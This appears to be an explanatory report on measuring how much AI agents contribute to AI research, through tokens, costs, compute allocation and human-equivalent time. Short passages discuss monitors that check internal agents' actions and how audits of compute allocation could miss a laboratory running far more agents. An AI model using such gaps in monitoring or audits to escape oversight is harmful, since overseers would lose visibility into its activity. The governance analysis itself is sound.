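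Forecasts also have to specify how fast each copy runs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects a leading company to be able to run about 1 million copies of superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute and mostly specialized inference chips. Each copy would think at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second, so together they would produce as much text as 50 million copies at human speed. The forecast takes human speed to be 10 words per second, while Epoch AI's calculation for OpenAI uses about 6.

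None of these numbers shows how many agents a laboratory will assign to research. The 7 million figure for OpenAI is based on all of its inference capacity, including the chips that serve ChatGPT. If a twentieth of that capacity went to internal agents, the same method would give 350,000 workers. Laboratories may also run fewer agents than their chips allow, because experiments need hardware too and each additional agent may contribute less than the one before.

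## Tokens: how much text agents process and what it costs

Two laboratories can run the same number of agents for the same number of hours and still process very different amounts of text. Counting tokens measures this difference, and multiplying the number of each kind of token by its price gives the cost in dollars. A total token count is not enough to calculate that cost, because one kind of token can cost fifty times as much as another.

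### Types of token

Input is the text a model reads, and output is the text it writes. Each comes in two kinds:

- New input is text the model has not processed before, such as a file the agent has just opened.
- Cached input is text the model processed at an earlier step, for which the provider has kept the intermediate results.
- Hidden reasoning is output the model writes to work through a problem before it answers. The user often cannot see it.
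- Visible output is the answer itself, including code and commands.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that output tokens cost the most because the model has to generate them one at a time. Cached input costs the least because the provider reuses earlier computation. Some providers also charge for storing text in the cache, and *FlowPlan* (2026) counts these "cache-write" tokens separately.

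Hidden reasoning makes prices hard to compare. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) warns that a model's listed price is not the price of a completed task. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, the Claude Opus models had a much higher price per token than Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent but returned only about 700 tokens per answer, while Grok averaged more than 10,000.

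Agents read far more than they write because the program around the model sends it the whole history again at every step. If the history starts at c tokens and grows by a tokens per step, the total input over n steps is

I = n × c + a × n(n − 1)/2.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each step adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500 and the rest are results from its commands. The model rereads all the earlier text at every step, so after 50 steps it has written 25,000 tokens and read 2.95 million, or 118 times as many. Only 108,000 of the tokens it read were new, so the cache can supply the other 96%. Doubling the number of steps to 100 raises the total input to 10.9 million tokens, about 3.7 times as much.

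The ratio of input to output tokens can be even higher in real logs. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) report that the median call to a coding agent at JetBrains, which makes software development tools, sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, followed one developer whose agent read 15.31 billion tokens and wrote 20.2 million. The cache supplied 99.3% of the input, which cut the bill by 88.6%.

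When a lab publishes only its total token count, that number mostly reflects how often its agents reread text. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) reports using about 186 million tokens per run, of which only 13 million were new content. It weights each type of token by its relative price (1 for cached input, 2 for new input and 12 for output), which reduces the total to between 34 and 42 million "equivalent tokens". This is a better measure than the raw total, but it depends on one company's price list.

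### The invented laboratory's bill

The invented laboratory's agents generate text for 1,200 hours a day. At 50 tokens per second, they write

1,200 × 3,600 × 50 = 216 million output tokens.

Suppose they also read twenty times as much cached input, or 4.32 billion tokens, and so little new input that its cost is negligible. At invented prices of $20 per million output tokens and $0.40 per million cached ones, the day costs

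216 × $20 + 4,320 × $0.40 = $6,048.

That is about $60 per researcher and $10 per task. Output makes up less than 5% of the tokens but 71% of the cost.

The prices are realistic, since OpenAI lists the same ones for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. But the ratio of twenty to one is low for coding agents. At JetBrains, generated text was less than 1% of all tokens. With a hundred times as much cached input as output, the invented laboratory would pay $12,960, or $130 per researcher, for the same agent-hours and the same amount of output.

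Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burns through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes a team of three that ran roughly 100 instances of Codex and used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, or about 20 billion a day. The invented laboratory also averages 100 instances but uses 4.5 billion tokens a day. The team's bill was $1.3 million, but it would have been about $300,000 without Fast Mode, which charges extra for speed.

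### OpenAI's spending per researcher

OpenAI's September post values agent use at API prices, which is what an outside customer would pay for the same tokens. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of inference per day, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Mink points out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that these figures don't show what OpenAI itself pays to run the agents. The real cost is probably lower, since a list price normally includes a profit margin.

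Converting the dollars back into tokens is hard without knowing which models the researchers used and how much of the text was cached. At the average of $0.57 per million tokens that Peng and colleagues' developer paid, $600 buys about 1.05 billion tokens. At the invented laboratory's mix and prices, it buys 450 million. The same mix on GPT-6 Astra yields 180 million, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists rates 2.5 times as high ($10 per million tokens for new input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output).

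The median and the 90th percentile also don't reveal the total. Consider two groups of 100 people:

| | Spending per day | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 49 people spend nothing, 40 spend $600 and 11 spend $7,000 | $101,000 | $1,010 |
| Group B | 51 people spend $600, 40 spend $7,000 and 9 spend $50,000 | $760,600 | $7,606 |

Both groups have a median of $600 and a 90th percentile of $7,000, but group B spends more than seven times as much as the other group. Because a median does not determine an average, dividing the $600 median by OpenAI's average of 24.8 agent-hours per human workday does not give the price of an agent-hour.

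Heavy users probably account for most of OpenAI's total. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users consumed 79% of the tokens, even though the engineer at the 90th percentile used only 4.3 times as many as the median engineer. At OpenAI that multiple is around 12. The JetBrains multiple covers five weeks, which evens out busy and quiet days, so the true difference between the two companies may be smaller.

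### The rise from late July

The median at OpenAI grew unevenly. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a line on OpenAI's chart that stays near zero through February, reaches about $150 by June, flattens into July and then climbs to roughly $600 in August. IT之家's *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026) gives the July value as $162.

Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fitted a trend to the spending. Rougher readings of the chart give similar results. Willison puts the median at about $50 by April, which implies that it doubled every 38 days on average until mid-August. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, puts it at $14 in late March, which implies a doubling every 26 days. These averages hide a flat stretch in early summer.

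Willison's best guess is that OpenAI's employees gained access in late July to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the jump is due to a higher price per token. If the median researcher switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra and used the same tokens, the value would rise from $162 to $405. Token use would then have to grow by only about half for the value to reach $600.

A new model can take over this quickly. At JetBrains, one that arrived during the study accounted for 45% of all spending within two weeks. But in the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on August 7, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analyzed. That figure covers training experiments rather than coding agents, so it does not refute Willison's guess. OpenAI has not confirmed the guess, and its post does not explain how it priced models that were not yet on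 sale.

Prices cannot explain all of the year's growth. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that "output" for the typical research employee rose 124-fold from December. "Output" here presumably means output tokens, a count that doesn't depend on price, but a reader could easily take it to mean research results.

### What the tokens are for

OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens using a scheme from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but its entries are too broad to track the automation of AI research. Epoch AI therefore listed more than sixty tasks at AI companies under six categories. "Monitoring runs", for example, covers watching training and evaluation runs, catching problems and getting runs working properly again.

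Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and still by far the largest in August, according to Free Press Journal. Researchers now ask their colleagues for help less often, which gives some independent support for the growth in technical help. Daily posts in an internal support channel staffed by people fell by more than half from January, according to IT之家.

The shares depend on which tokens OpenAI counts. An agent that checks a training run every ten minutes for a week makes 1,008 checks. If it reads 50,000 tokens and writes 100 each time, it reads about 50 million tokens and writes about 100,000 over the week. Monitoring would therefore have a much larger share in a chart of input tokens than in one of output tokens.

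The timing of the checks also affects their cost. The cheapest cache setting that Bai and colleagues priced keeps text for five minutes. An agent that returns after ten minutes would pay for the text as new input each time. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, a week of reading would cost about $200 instead of $20.

Token share is also a crude measure of importance, because short conversations use very few of the tokens. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* reports that agentic work through Codex accounts for 99.8% of the company's weekly output tokens, so a chat that changes a researcher's mind about a project is counted in the other 0.2%.

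High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of output tokens, but agents may help with it much more often than that share suggests. JetBrains surveyed its employees about the coding agents they had used that week, and technical staff reported using them for planning in 39% of evaluations and for brainstorming in 49%. These are self-reports from a different company, but they show that an activity can be common even if it requires little text. The amount of planning text can also grow while its share stays flat. If a laboratory's total output grows 40-fold and planning stays at 1% of it, its agents write 40 times as much planning text.

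### Same work, different totals

Token counts and dollars can change even if the work does not. In each row below, the invented laboratory completes the same tasks.

| Change | Tokens per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 billion | $6,048 |
| A wordier model writes and rereads twice as much | 9.1 billion | $12,096 |
| A new tokenizer splits the same text into 20% fewer tokens | 3.6 billion | $4,838 |
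| All prices fall by half | 4.5 billion | $3,024 |
| 60 tasks fail, and agents retry each one ten times without success | 9.1 billion | $12,096 |
| A better model needs half as many tokens | 2.3 billion | $3,024 |

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. Changing it changes the unit of measurement, so token counts from before and after the change aren't comparable, even if the work is the same.

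The retries row is the most worrying, because 600 additional attempts double the bill without completing any more tasks. Failures can also cost more than successes. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on tasks that every model failed than on tasks that every model solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. A likely reason is that models cannot reliably detect when to stop trying.

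OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra next generation work* claims that the company trained Astra to complete tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries. If that is right, a laboratory that adopts Astra could get more done while using fewer tokens. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) warns that a model with cheaper tokens may need more attempts or more human review. Both arguments help to sell an expensive model, but the reasoning is sound.

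Spending and token counts can move in opposite directions. Suppose the invented laboratory switches to a model with Astra's prices and needs 40% fewer tokens. Its token count falls from 4.5 to 2.7 billion, but its bill rises by half to $9,072. If it instead switches to GPT-6 Sol, which costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and needs 50% more tokens, the count rises to 6.8 billion and the bill falls to $4,536.

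Cost can also rise while token use falls without a change of model. *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression* (2026) tests a method that shortens what an agent has to reread. Cached input fell from 2.60 to 1.82 million tokens per task, while new input rose from about 49,000 to 201,000. Total input fell by 24%, but at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices its cost would have risen by 24%, from $1.23 to $1.53.

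People can also inflate token counts on purpose. Agarwal and colleagues describe a dashboard at Meta on which employees competed to use the most tokens, until it was taken down after press reports. OpenAI has not reported anything similar among its researchers, but any lab that treats token use as a sign of productivity gives its staff a reason to waste tokens.

### How much token use varies for the same task

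Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. One run could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem, but the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy was slightly higher in the second-cheapest run than in the cheapest and then leveled off. In the expensive runs, the models viewed and edited the same files repeatedly much more often.

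The time a human expert would need does not predict token use well. About 7% of the problems that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models also predicted their own token use poorly. The best correlation between predicted and actual tokens was 0.39, and all eight models tended to underestimate.

Random variation matters less for a whole laboratory than for a single task because high and low runs partly cancel out. If the standard deviation of a task's token use equals its mean, the total for 600 independent tasks typically varies by only about 4%. But differences between models persist across tasks. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and the gap remained on problems that all the models solved. Changing models can therefore cause a large, lasting change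 in the number of tokens a laboratory uses for the same tasks.

Token use is also only loosely related to output when people choose their own tasks. Agarwal and colleagues compared the token use of 404 JetBrains engineers with their commits, the sets of code changes they saved to the company's repositories. Engineers made only about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th.

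Some of the tokens without matching commits may be waste, and respondents to the JetBrains survey complained about wrong or low-quality results. But research, planning and abandoned prototypes can all be useful without appearing in commits. In the same survey, 59% said their week with the agents had included experiments and learning with no tangible value yet. Such work would be at least as common in an AI laboratory, where many experiments fail and a negative result can still help researchers decide what to try next.

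## Inference compute: how much hardware serves research

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so anyone who knows the model's size can convert tokens into compute. For each token, the chips multiply every parameter in use by a number and add the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter:

FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Only active parameters count, because many large models consist of specialized parts and use just a few of them for any one token.

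Suppose the invented laboratory's model has 100 billion active parameters. Its agents write 216 million tokens a day, which takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 2.16 × 10⁸ = 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A chip that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about a tenth of what an Nvidia H100 can reach in theory, would take 432,000 seconds, or 120 hours, to generate everything the laboratory's agents write in a day. Five such chips could therefore do it in a day. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second needs 10¹³ operations per second, so one chip can serve ten agents at once.

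The result depends heavily on model size, which leading laboratories rarely publish. Denain and colleagues considered a range for GPT-5 that corresponds to 50 to 300 billion active parameters. Across that range, the same 216 million tokens would take 60 to 360 chip-hours.

### What the rule leaves out

The 120 chip-hours cover only writing. Each new input token needs the same two operations per parameter, and the agent in the earlier 50-step example read 108,000 new tokens while writing 25,000. At that ratio, reading would take the invented laboratory another 520 chip-hours if chips processed input no faster than output. It would take fewer in practice, because a chip can process many input tokens in parallel and so wastes less of its speed. GPT-6 Astra's prices are consistent with this, since new input costs a fifth as much per token as output but takes about as much arithmetic.

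Cached input adds much less compute. Without a cache, the laboratory's agents would need 2,400 chip-hours a day to reread their 4.32 billion tokens, 20 times what they need for writing.

Long histories add arithmetic even with a cache. For each new token, the model looks back over the earlier text in a step called attention, and the work grows with the length of that text. A model with 80 layers, each 10,000 numbers wide, has roughly 100 billion parameters. Attention in this model takes about 4 × 80 × 10,000 = 3.2 million operations for every earlier token. With 62,500 tokens of history, attention takes 200 billion operations per new token, as many as the parameters require, so the arithmetic is double that for a token with no history. Some newer models reduce this work by looking back at only selected parts of the text.

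A count of operations excludes idle hardware, but a count of chip-hours may include it. At its peak the invented laboratory runs 400 agents, and if half of them are writing, they need 20 chips. If the laboratory reserves those 20 chips all day, it allocates 480 chip-hours to do 120 chip-hours of work, and it could publish either number.

The amount of computation in a chip-hour also depends on the chip. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours of every workload in a database, and their sample entries list the type of chip for each one. Without the chip type, a laboratory that switched to faster chips could appear to have cut its research.

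### Sorting compute by purpose

Agents must share hardware with a laboratory's other work. Chan and colleagues propose that companies measure how much compute goes to each of seven uses. The table applies their list to the invented laboratory, assuming it runs 1,000 chips all day.

| Use | What it involves | Chip-hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Training a new model on a very large body of text | 6,000 |
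| Mid-training | Further training on smaller, more carefully chosen data | 1,000 |
| Post-training | Training the model to follow instructions and complete tasks | 3,000 |
| Evaluation | Testing what models can do and how they behave | 400 |
| Experiments | Trying out research ideas, often on small models | 4,480 |
| Internal inference | Running models for the laboratory's own staff and agents | 120 |
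| External deployment | Running models for customers | 9,000 |

The first six rows add up to 15,000 chip-hours of research compute. The agents' writing accounts for 0.8% of that, although they work three hours for every hour of human labor. So a laboratory can run a lot of machine labor on a small part of its hardware.

Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift compute toward internal inference. They suggest comparing internal inference with external deployment, because a company that buys more chips may expand both. In the invented laboratory, internal inference equals 1.3% of external deployment. If both double, the ratio stays the same, which points to growth of the company as a whole. If only internal inference doubles, the ratio rises to 2.7%, which points to automation.

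The ratio can also change for other reasons. A more efficient model might do the same research with half the compute, which would lower internal inference without a decline in automation. A popular new product would raise external deployment and make the agents' share look smaller. Chan and colleagues warn that investors' demands may influence the division, and that companies with different research workflows may classify the same activity differently.

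Most of the raw data should already exist, because companies track compute closely to control costs and plan pre-training runs months ahead on dedicated hardware. The hard part is labeling each job. Chan and colleagues suggest that one automatic classifier could tag the jobs on a company's cluster and another could tag the logs of its internal agents and chats.

### Compute's share of research spending

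Chan and colleagues also propose a measure in money, which they call the capital share:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Total spending includes labor, compute and other costs. As AI systems take over work from people, spending on compute should grow relative to spending on staff. Companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes, and standard tax definitions of research could make the figures easier to compare.

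Suppose the invented laboratory pays $3 per chip-hour, so its research compute costs $45,000 a day. If it also spends $150,000 a day on staff and $5,000 on everything else, its capital share is 22.5%.

| Change | Capital share |
|---|---|
| None | 22.5% |
| Agents write twice as much | 22.6% |
| Agents write twice as much and a fifth of the staff leaves | 26.6% |
| Pre-training doubles | 28.9% |
| The price of a chip-hour doubles | 36.7% |

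Doubling the agents' work hardly changes the capital share, because generating their text takes so few chips. Larger training runs and higher chip prices change it far more, and Chan and colleagues give both as reasons why a rising share may not indicate automation. Waste is a third reason, since idle or badly used chips also cost money. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the capital share together with the distribution of compute, which would separate spending on inference from spending on training.

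The breakdown of spending that Toner and colleagues propose would be more informative here. It lists AI agents, AI tools and synthetic data separately from staff and general compute, so a doubling of agent use would appear on its own line. Chan and colleagues also mention a more ambitious variant, the network-adjusted capital share, which would measure how far AI research could sustain itself without human labor anywhere in its supply chain, including in chip factories.

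### Which inference is labor

All these measures require someone to decide which inference counts as research labor. A reasonable test is whether the laboratory would otherwise have needed a person to do the work. Four common uses of compute are hard to classify.

During reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can occupy a large part of the chips used for this training. It doesn't count as labor, because the laboratory uses the attempts to improve the model and doesn't need the answers themselves. Suppose these attempts take 2,000 of the invented laboratory's 3,000 post-training chip-hours. Counting them as internal inference would raise that total from 120 to 2,120 chip-hours, nearly 18 times as much, although the agents did no additional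 research.

Synthetic training data, meaning text or tasks that a model writes for another model to learn from, can count as either research labor or raw material. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of a leading AI company said he had used AI tools to generate around a thousand new practice environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. This is labor, because people otherwise design such environments. If a script has a model rephrase a billion web pages, however, the output is closer to a raw material, because no laboratory would have hired people to write it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, lists synthetic data among research activities other than training, while Chan and colleagues' seven uses have no separate category for it. In the invented laboratory, 500 of the chip-hours under "experiments" might go to bulk rewriting.

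Models that monitor other agents do the work of a supervisor, so they pass the test. At Anthropic, according to Mint, an online monitor checks every action of the agents on the main internal platform before the action takes effect. Because this is oversight rather than research, a laboratory that introduced monitors and counted them with its research agents would report more labor without getting more research done. Dean and Larsen's log avoids this problem by listing monitoring as a separate type of workload.

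The compute a monitor needs depends on its size. A monitor with 10 billion active parameters would need 12 chip-hours to read the invented laboratory's 216 million output tokens once, and the laboratory might record those hours under evaluation. A monitor as large as the agents' own model would need 120 chip-hours, as many as the agents use for writing. Compute for monitors that screen customers' requests belongs under external deployment.

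When an agent launches an experiment, its labor consists of choosing the experiment, writing the code and interpreting the result. The chips that run the experiment are equipment, just as they would be if a person had launched it. If agents' experiments used 600 chip-hours, adding those to the 120 that the agents themselves used would multiply the agents' apparent labor by six. A large training run could multiply it by hundreds.

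Compute for experiments that agents design is still worth reporting separately. Toner and colleagues suggest that the ratio of this compute to the compute for human-designed experiments could indicate how far a company's leaders trust agents to judge which experiments are worth running. IFP also wants companies to publish this ratio. The two categories will often be hard to separate, for instance when a researcher proposes an idea and the agent chooses twelve ways of testing it.

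If the invented laboratory counted all four cases as agent labor, the total would be 3,232 chip-hours, or 21.5% of research compute. Under the test above, it would be about 132 chip-hours, or 0.9%. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, so a published figure for internal inference is of little use unless readers know whether that case was counted.

### Anthropic's safety shares

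Anthropic has published two figures that divide its research compute by goal instead of by activity. From July 13 to 20, 2026, about 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety work. The safety share of its compute for AI-driven research was about 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment (making models behave as people intend), interpretability (studying how they work internally) and evaluation tests as examples of safety work. It describes the compute behind the second figure as guided by AI agents, which could cover both the text agents write and the experiments they launch.

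The two percentages together reveal something about a number that neither of them states. Let a be the AI-driven share of all research compute. If both figures use the same definition of safety, AI-driven safety work takes up 12% of a, and it cannot exceed the 6% that all safety work takes up:

0.12 × a ≤ 0.06, so a ≤ 0.5.

So at most about half of Anthropic's research compute was AI-driven that week. The same arithmetic implies that the AI-driven share of compute was twice as high for safety research as for the company's research overall. If a was 20%, for example, agents guided 40% of the compute for safety. This may be because large training runs use a lot of compute but are neither safety work nor AI-driven. If so, the 12% doesn't necessarily mean that agents prefer safety projects or that Anthropic assigns them more safety work.

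A laboratory can devote a small share of its compute to safety research but a large share of its effort. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, safety research usually needs less compute than training large models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company considers both figures conservative and notes that some safety research relies more on human expertise. Two laboratories with safety teams of the same size could report very different percentages if one were training a bigger model.

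A single week is a short sample for the same reason. If the invented laboratory spent 900 of its 15,000 research chip-hours on safety, it would also report 6%. If it then doubled its pre-training, the figure would drop to 4.3% even if it cut no safety work. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if companies agree to coordinate the pace of development.

A company has some room to improve its safety figure by choosing what counts as safety. For example, testing whether a model can write malicious code helps assess a danger, but the results can also guide training that makes models better at programming. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing*, suggest a strict approach. They would rather classify harmless work as "capabilities", meaning work that makes AI more powerful, than miss work that speeds up AI. They also accept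 misclassifying activities that use very little compute. This approach would suit a rule that limits capabilities research, but it would understate a laboratory's spending on safety.

### How compute moved at OpenAI

OpenAI's September post shows that a laboratory can quickly move compute from one use to another. The August restrictions cut the chips for Astra-class models by 59.2% in the analyzed reinforcement learning workloads, but the chips for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

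These percentages are enough to calculate the original split. If Astra-class models had A chips and the others had B, then

0.85 × 0.592 × A = 0.172 × B, so B ≈ 2.9 × A.

Astra-class models thus had about a quarter of the chips before the restrictions. For every 100 chips in the analyzed workloads, the division changed roughly as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
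| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The total fell by only about 2%, so the first row alone, which fell by more than half, would overstate how much restrictions cut this research. OpenAI concludes that researchers will find other uses for compute when new controls limit one use. Its employees' accounts support this conclusion.

The evidence is thin, since it covers one week and one type of training at one company. The weeks before were also unusual, with most of the Astra-class compute in these workloads going to tests of safety and security improvements between July 20 and August 6. Teams were still adapting to the restrictions that followed the July shutdown, so some of the growth in other models may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution. The data also describe allocated chips, which may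 sit idle while researchers rewrite their code.

### Whether companies should publish these figures

Outsiders can estimate a laboratory's total compute, but only the laboratory knows how much of it serves agents that do research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference together. Chan and colleagues note that estimates based on spending can show somewhat more, but not the fine detail.

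IFP wants AI companies to publish, among other things, how much compute they use for pre-training, for several kinds of post-training, for other research and for customers. It points out that openness used to be normal. For example, OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and Google published in 2022 how its models improved with more compute and data. According to Infobae, Anthropic argues that a better view of how companies produce models would help connect inputs such as compute with the resulting capabilities.

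Companies have a commercial reason not to publish how they distribute their compute. Chan and colleagues rate this information as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources relative to its rivals' and how productively it uses them. Many leading companies stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024, although the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure.

If a company published percentages instead of chip numbers, competitors could still estimate the chip numbers. For example, if OpenAI reported that internal inference took 5% of its compute, a competitor could multiply this by the outside estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for 2025 to get 85,000 H100-equivalents.

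IFP considers the concerns about secrecy manageable. It argues that publishing most industry-level technical figures would give little away, because the leading American and Chinese companies probably know them already. This is plausible for general facts about how models improve, but rivals are much less likely to know how a particular company divides its chips this month. For such figures, IFP argues that the public interest outweighs the commercial harm. That is a value judgment, and a company protecting a lead will probably disagree.

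OpenAI supports mandatory tracking, but it also wants to protect proprietary information and has not said that the requirement should include compute by purpose. Its September post gives percentage changes in allocation but no absolute numbers.

OpenAI has released other sensitive data, however. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi, describes how the company published internal perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores give competitors a clearer picture but considered shared safety measures more urgent. In the same discussion, a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, doubted that compute alone measures progress well, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

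Supporters of disclosure disagree about whether the law should require it. IFP opposes a mandate and would rely instead on pressure from employees and industry bodies. Companies now share some information with government agencies informally, and Toner and colleagues report a worry that strict requirements could give company lawyers more say over what the companies share. A law might also fix a list of indicators that soon becomes outdated. But Toner and colleagues also note that if disclosure is voluntary, companies may choose figures that support a favorable story, for instance to attract investors.

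Confidential reporting is a compromise. Toner and colleagues suggest giving detailed figures to the government and general ones to the public. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting systems, and they name the distribution of compute and the capital share as promising candidates for such reporting. The public might then see only totals for the whole industry.

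Such totals protect secrets only if enough companies contribute. With two companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With five companies of equal size, this no longer works, but the total becomes less useful as a warning. If all five spent 2% of their compute on internal inference and one of them jumped to 20%, the industry figure would rise only to 5.6%. The public couldn't tell whether one company had increased its share sharply or all five had increased theirs moderately. A government that received the separate figures could tell, so the confidential tier is more valuable than the public one.

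Confidential figures could still be wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may understate automation for fear of government intervention, and they suggest that independent organizations corroborate the numbers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes regular reports that outside auditors verify, ideally with government support. He wants companies to slow AI development and argues that nearly any limit on research requires an account of how they use their compute, because they could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. This concern is credible because OpenAI's researchers redirected most of the affected compute within a week in August, without trying to evade anything.

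Auditors could probably verify the large categories before the small ones. Dean and Larsen, who support the same proposal, argue that additional checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, an audit could confirm that the invented laboratory uses a quarter of its chips for pre-training. But its agents' writing uses only 0.5% of the chips, so the laboratory could run ten times as many agents without the audit detecting it.

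## Converting agent time into human research time

Agent-hours, instances, tokens and chip-hours all measure machine activity. To compare them with a research staff, we need to convert them into human-researcher equivalents, the number of researchers whose work the agents would replace. The naive rule counts one agent-workday as one researcher-day. Under this rule, the invented laboratory's 300 agent-workdays would replace 300 researchers for a day, and OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would be equivalent to adding about three researchers for each person on its research staff.

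Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* follows this rule and claims that the agents do 3.1 times more work than the researchers, but adds that OpenAI has not fully replaced its engineers.

The naive rule holds only under three conditions:

- Agents and researchers work at the same speed.
- Their results are equally reliable.
- Agents do the tasks that researchers would otherwise have done.

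Suppose a person would need two hours for each of the invented laboratory's 600 tasks. The agents take four, so they work at half of human speed, and their 300 agent-workdays correspond to at most 150 researcher-days. Counting each agent-workday as a researcher-day therefore overstates the human research time here, and can understate it when agents are faster than people.

### Starting from the tasks

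A better rule starts from the tasks instead of the runtime. It adds up the time a person would have needed for each task, keeps only the tasks with usable results, and subtracts the time people spent instructing the agents, checking their work and repairing it. For n tasks, the human time saved is

T = (u₁h₁ − s₁) + (u₂h₂ − s₂) + … + (uₙhₙ − sₙ).

Here h is the time a person would have needed, u is 1 if the result is usable and 0 if it isn't, and s is the time people spend supervising. Suppose 60% of the hypothetical laboratory's results are usable and each task takes 15 minutes of supervision.

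| Step | Hours | Researcher-days |
|---|---|---|
| Human time for 600 tasks of 2 hours | 1,200 | 150 |
| Human time for the 60% with usable results | 720 | 90 |
| After subtracting 15 minutes of supervision per task | 570 | 71 |
| The same, if only half of the usable work was worth a researcher's time | 210 | 26 |

In the last row the usable hours fall from 720 to 360, but the laboratory still spends all 150 hours on supervision. The agents therefore add 26 to 71 researcher-days to the staff's 100, compared with the 300 they would add under the naive rule.

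Agent runtime isn't in the formula, so chip speed doesn't distort the result. If the invented laboratory's model generated text twice as fast, the naive rule would give 225 researcher-days instead of 300, but the task-based rule would still give 71.

The formula also describes a simple choice that a researcher makes. If she delegates a task, she spends s on supervision, and if the result is unusable she does the task herself. With a success probability of p, she expects to spend s + (1 − p)h instead of h, so she saves

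ph − s.

In a review of ways to measure what agents can do, METR describes a similar calculation from GDPval, a test of AI models on professional work. The calculation combines how often the model's work beats a person's with the time it takes to generate the work, have an expert review it and have a person rework it.

In the invented laboratory, delegating saves 0.6 × 2 − 0.25 = 0.95 hours, or 57 minutes, per task. Delegating saves time when p is greater than s/h. With 15 minutes of supervision, the agent has to succeed more than one time in eight on a two-hour task, but more than three times in four on a 20-minute task. A laboratory can therefore lose time by delegating many small tasks, even if its agents are fairly good at them.

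### How long a person would have taken

The most reliable way to find h is to time people doing the task. METR does this for its tests, but it is expensive. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers could also take weeks off work to do it. A laboratory whose agents attempt hundreds of tasks a day can't time people on all of them, so it has to estimate h, often by asking a model.

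METR used two methods to estimate the effort behind improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort for each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, which is encouraging, but METR considers the number very uncertain.

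The interviews also showed that most of the contributors' time went into ideas that didn't work. An estimate based only on the finished change, which may be ten lines long, would leave out that time. In research this error could be large, because a person often can't know which ten lines to write without trying other ideas first.

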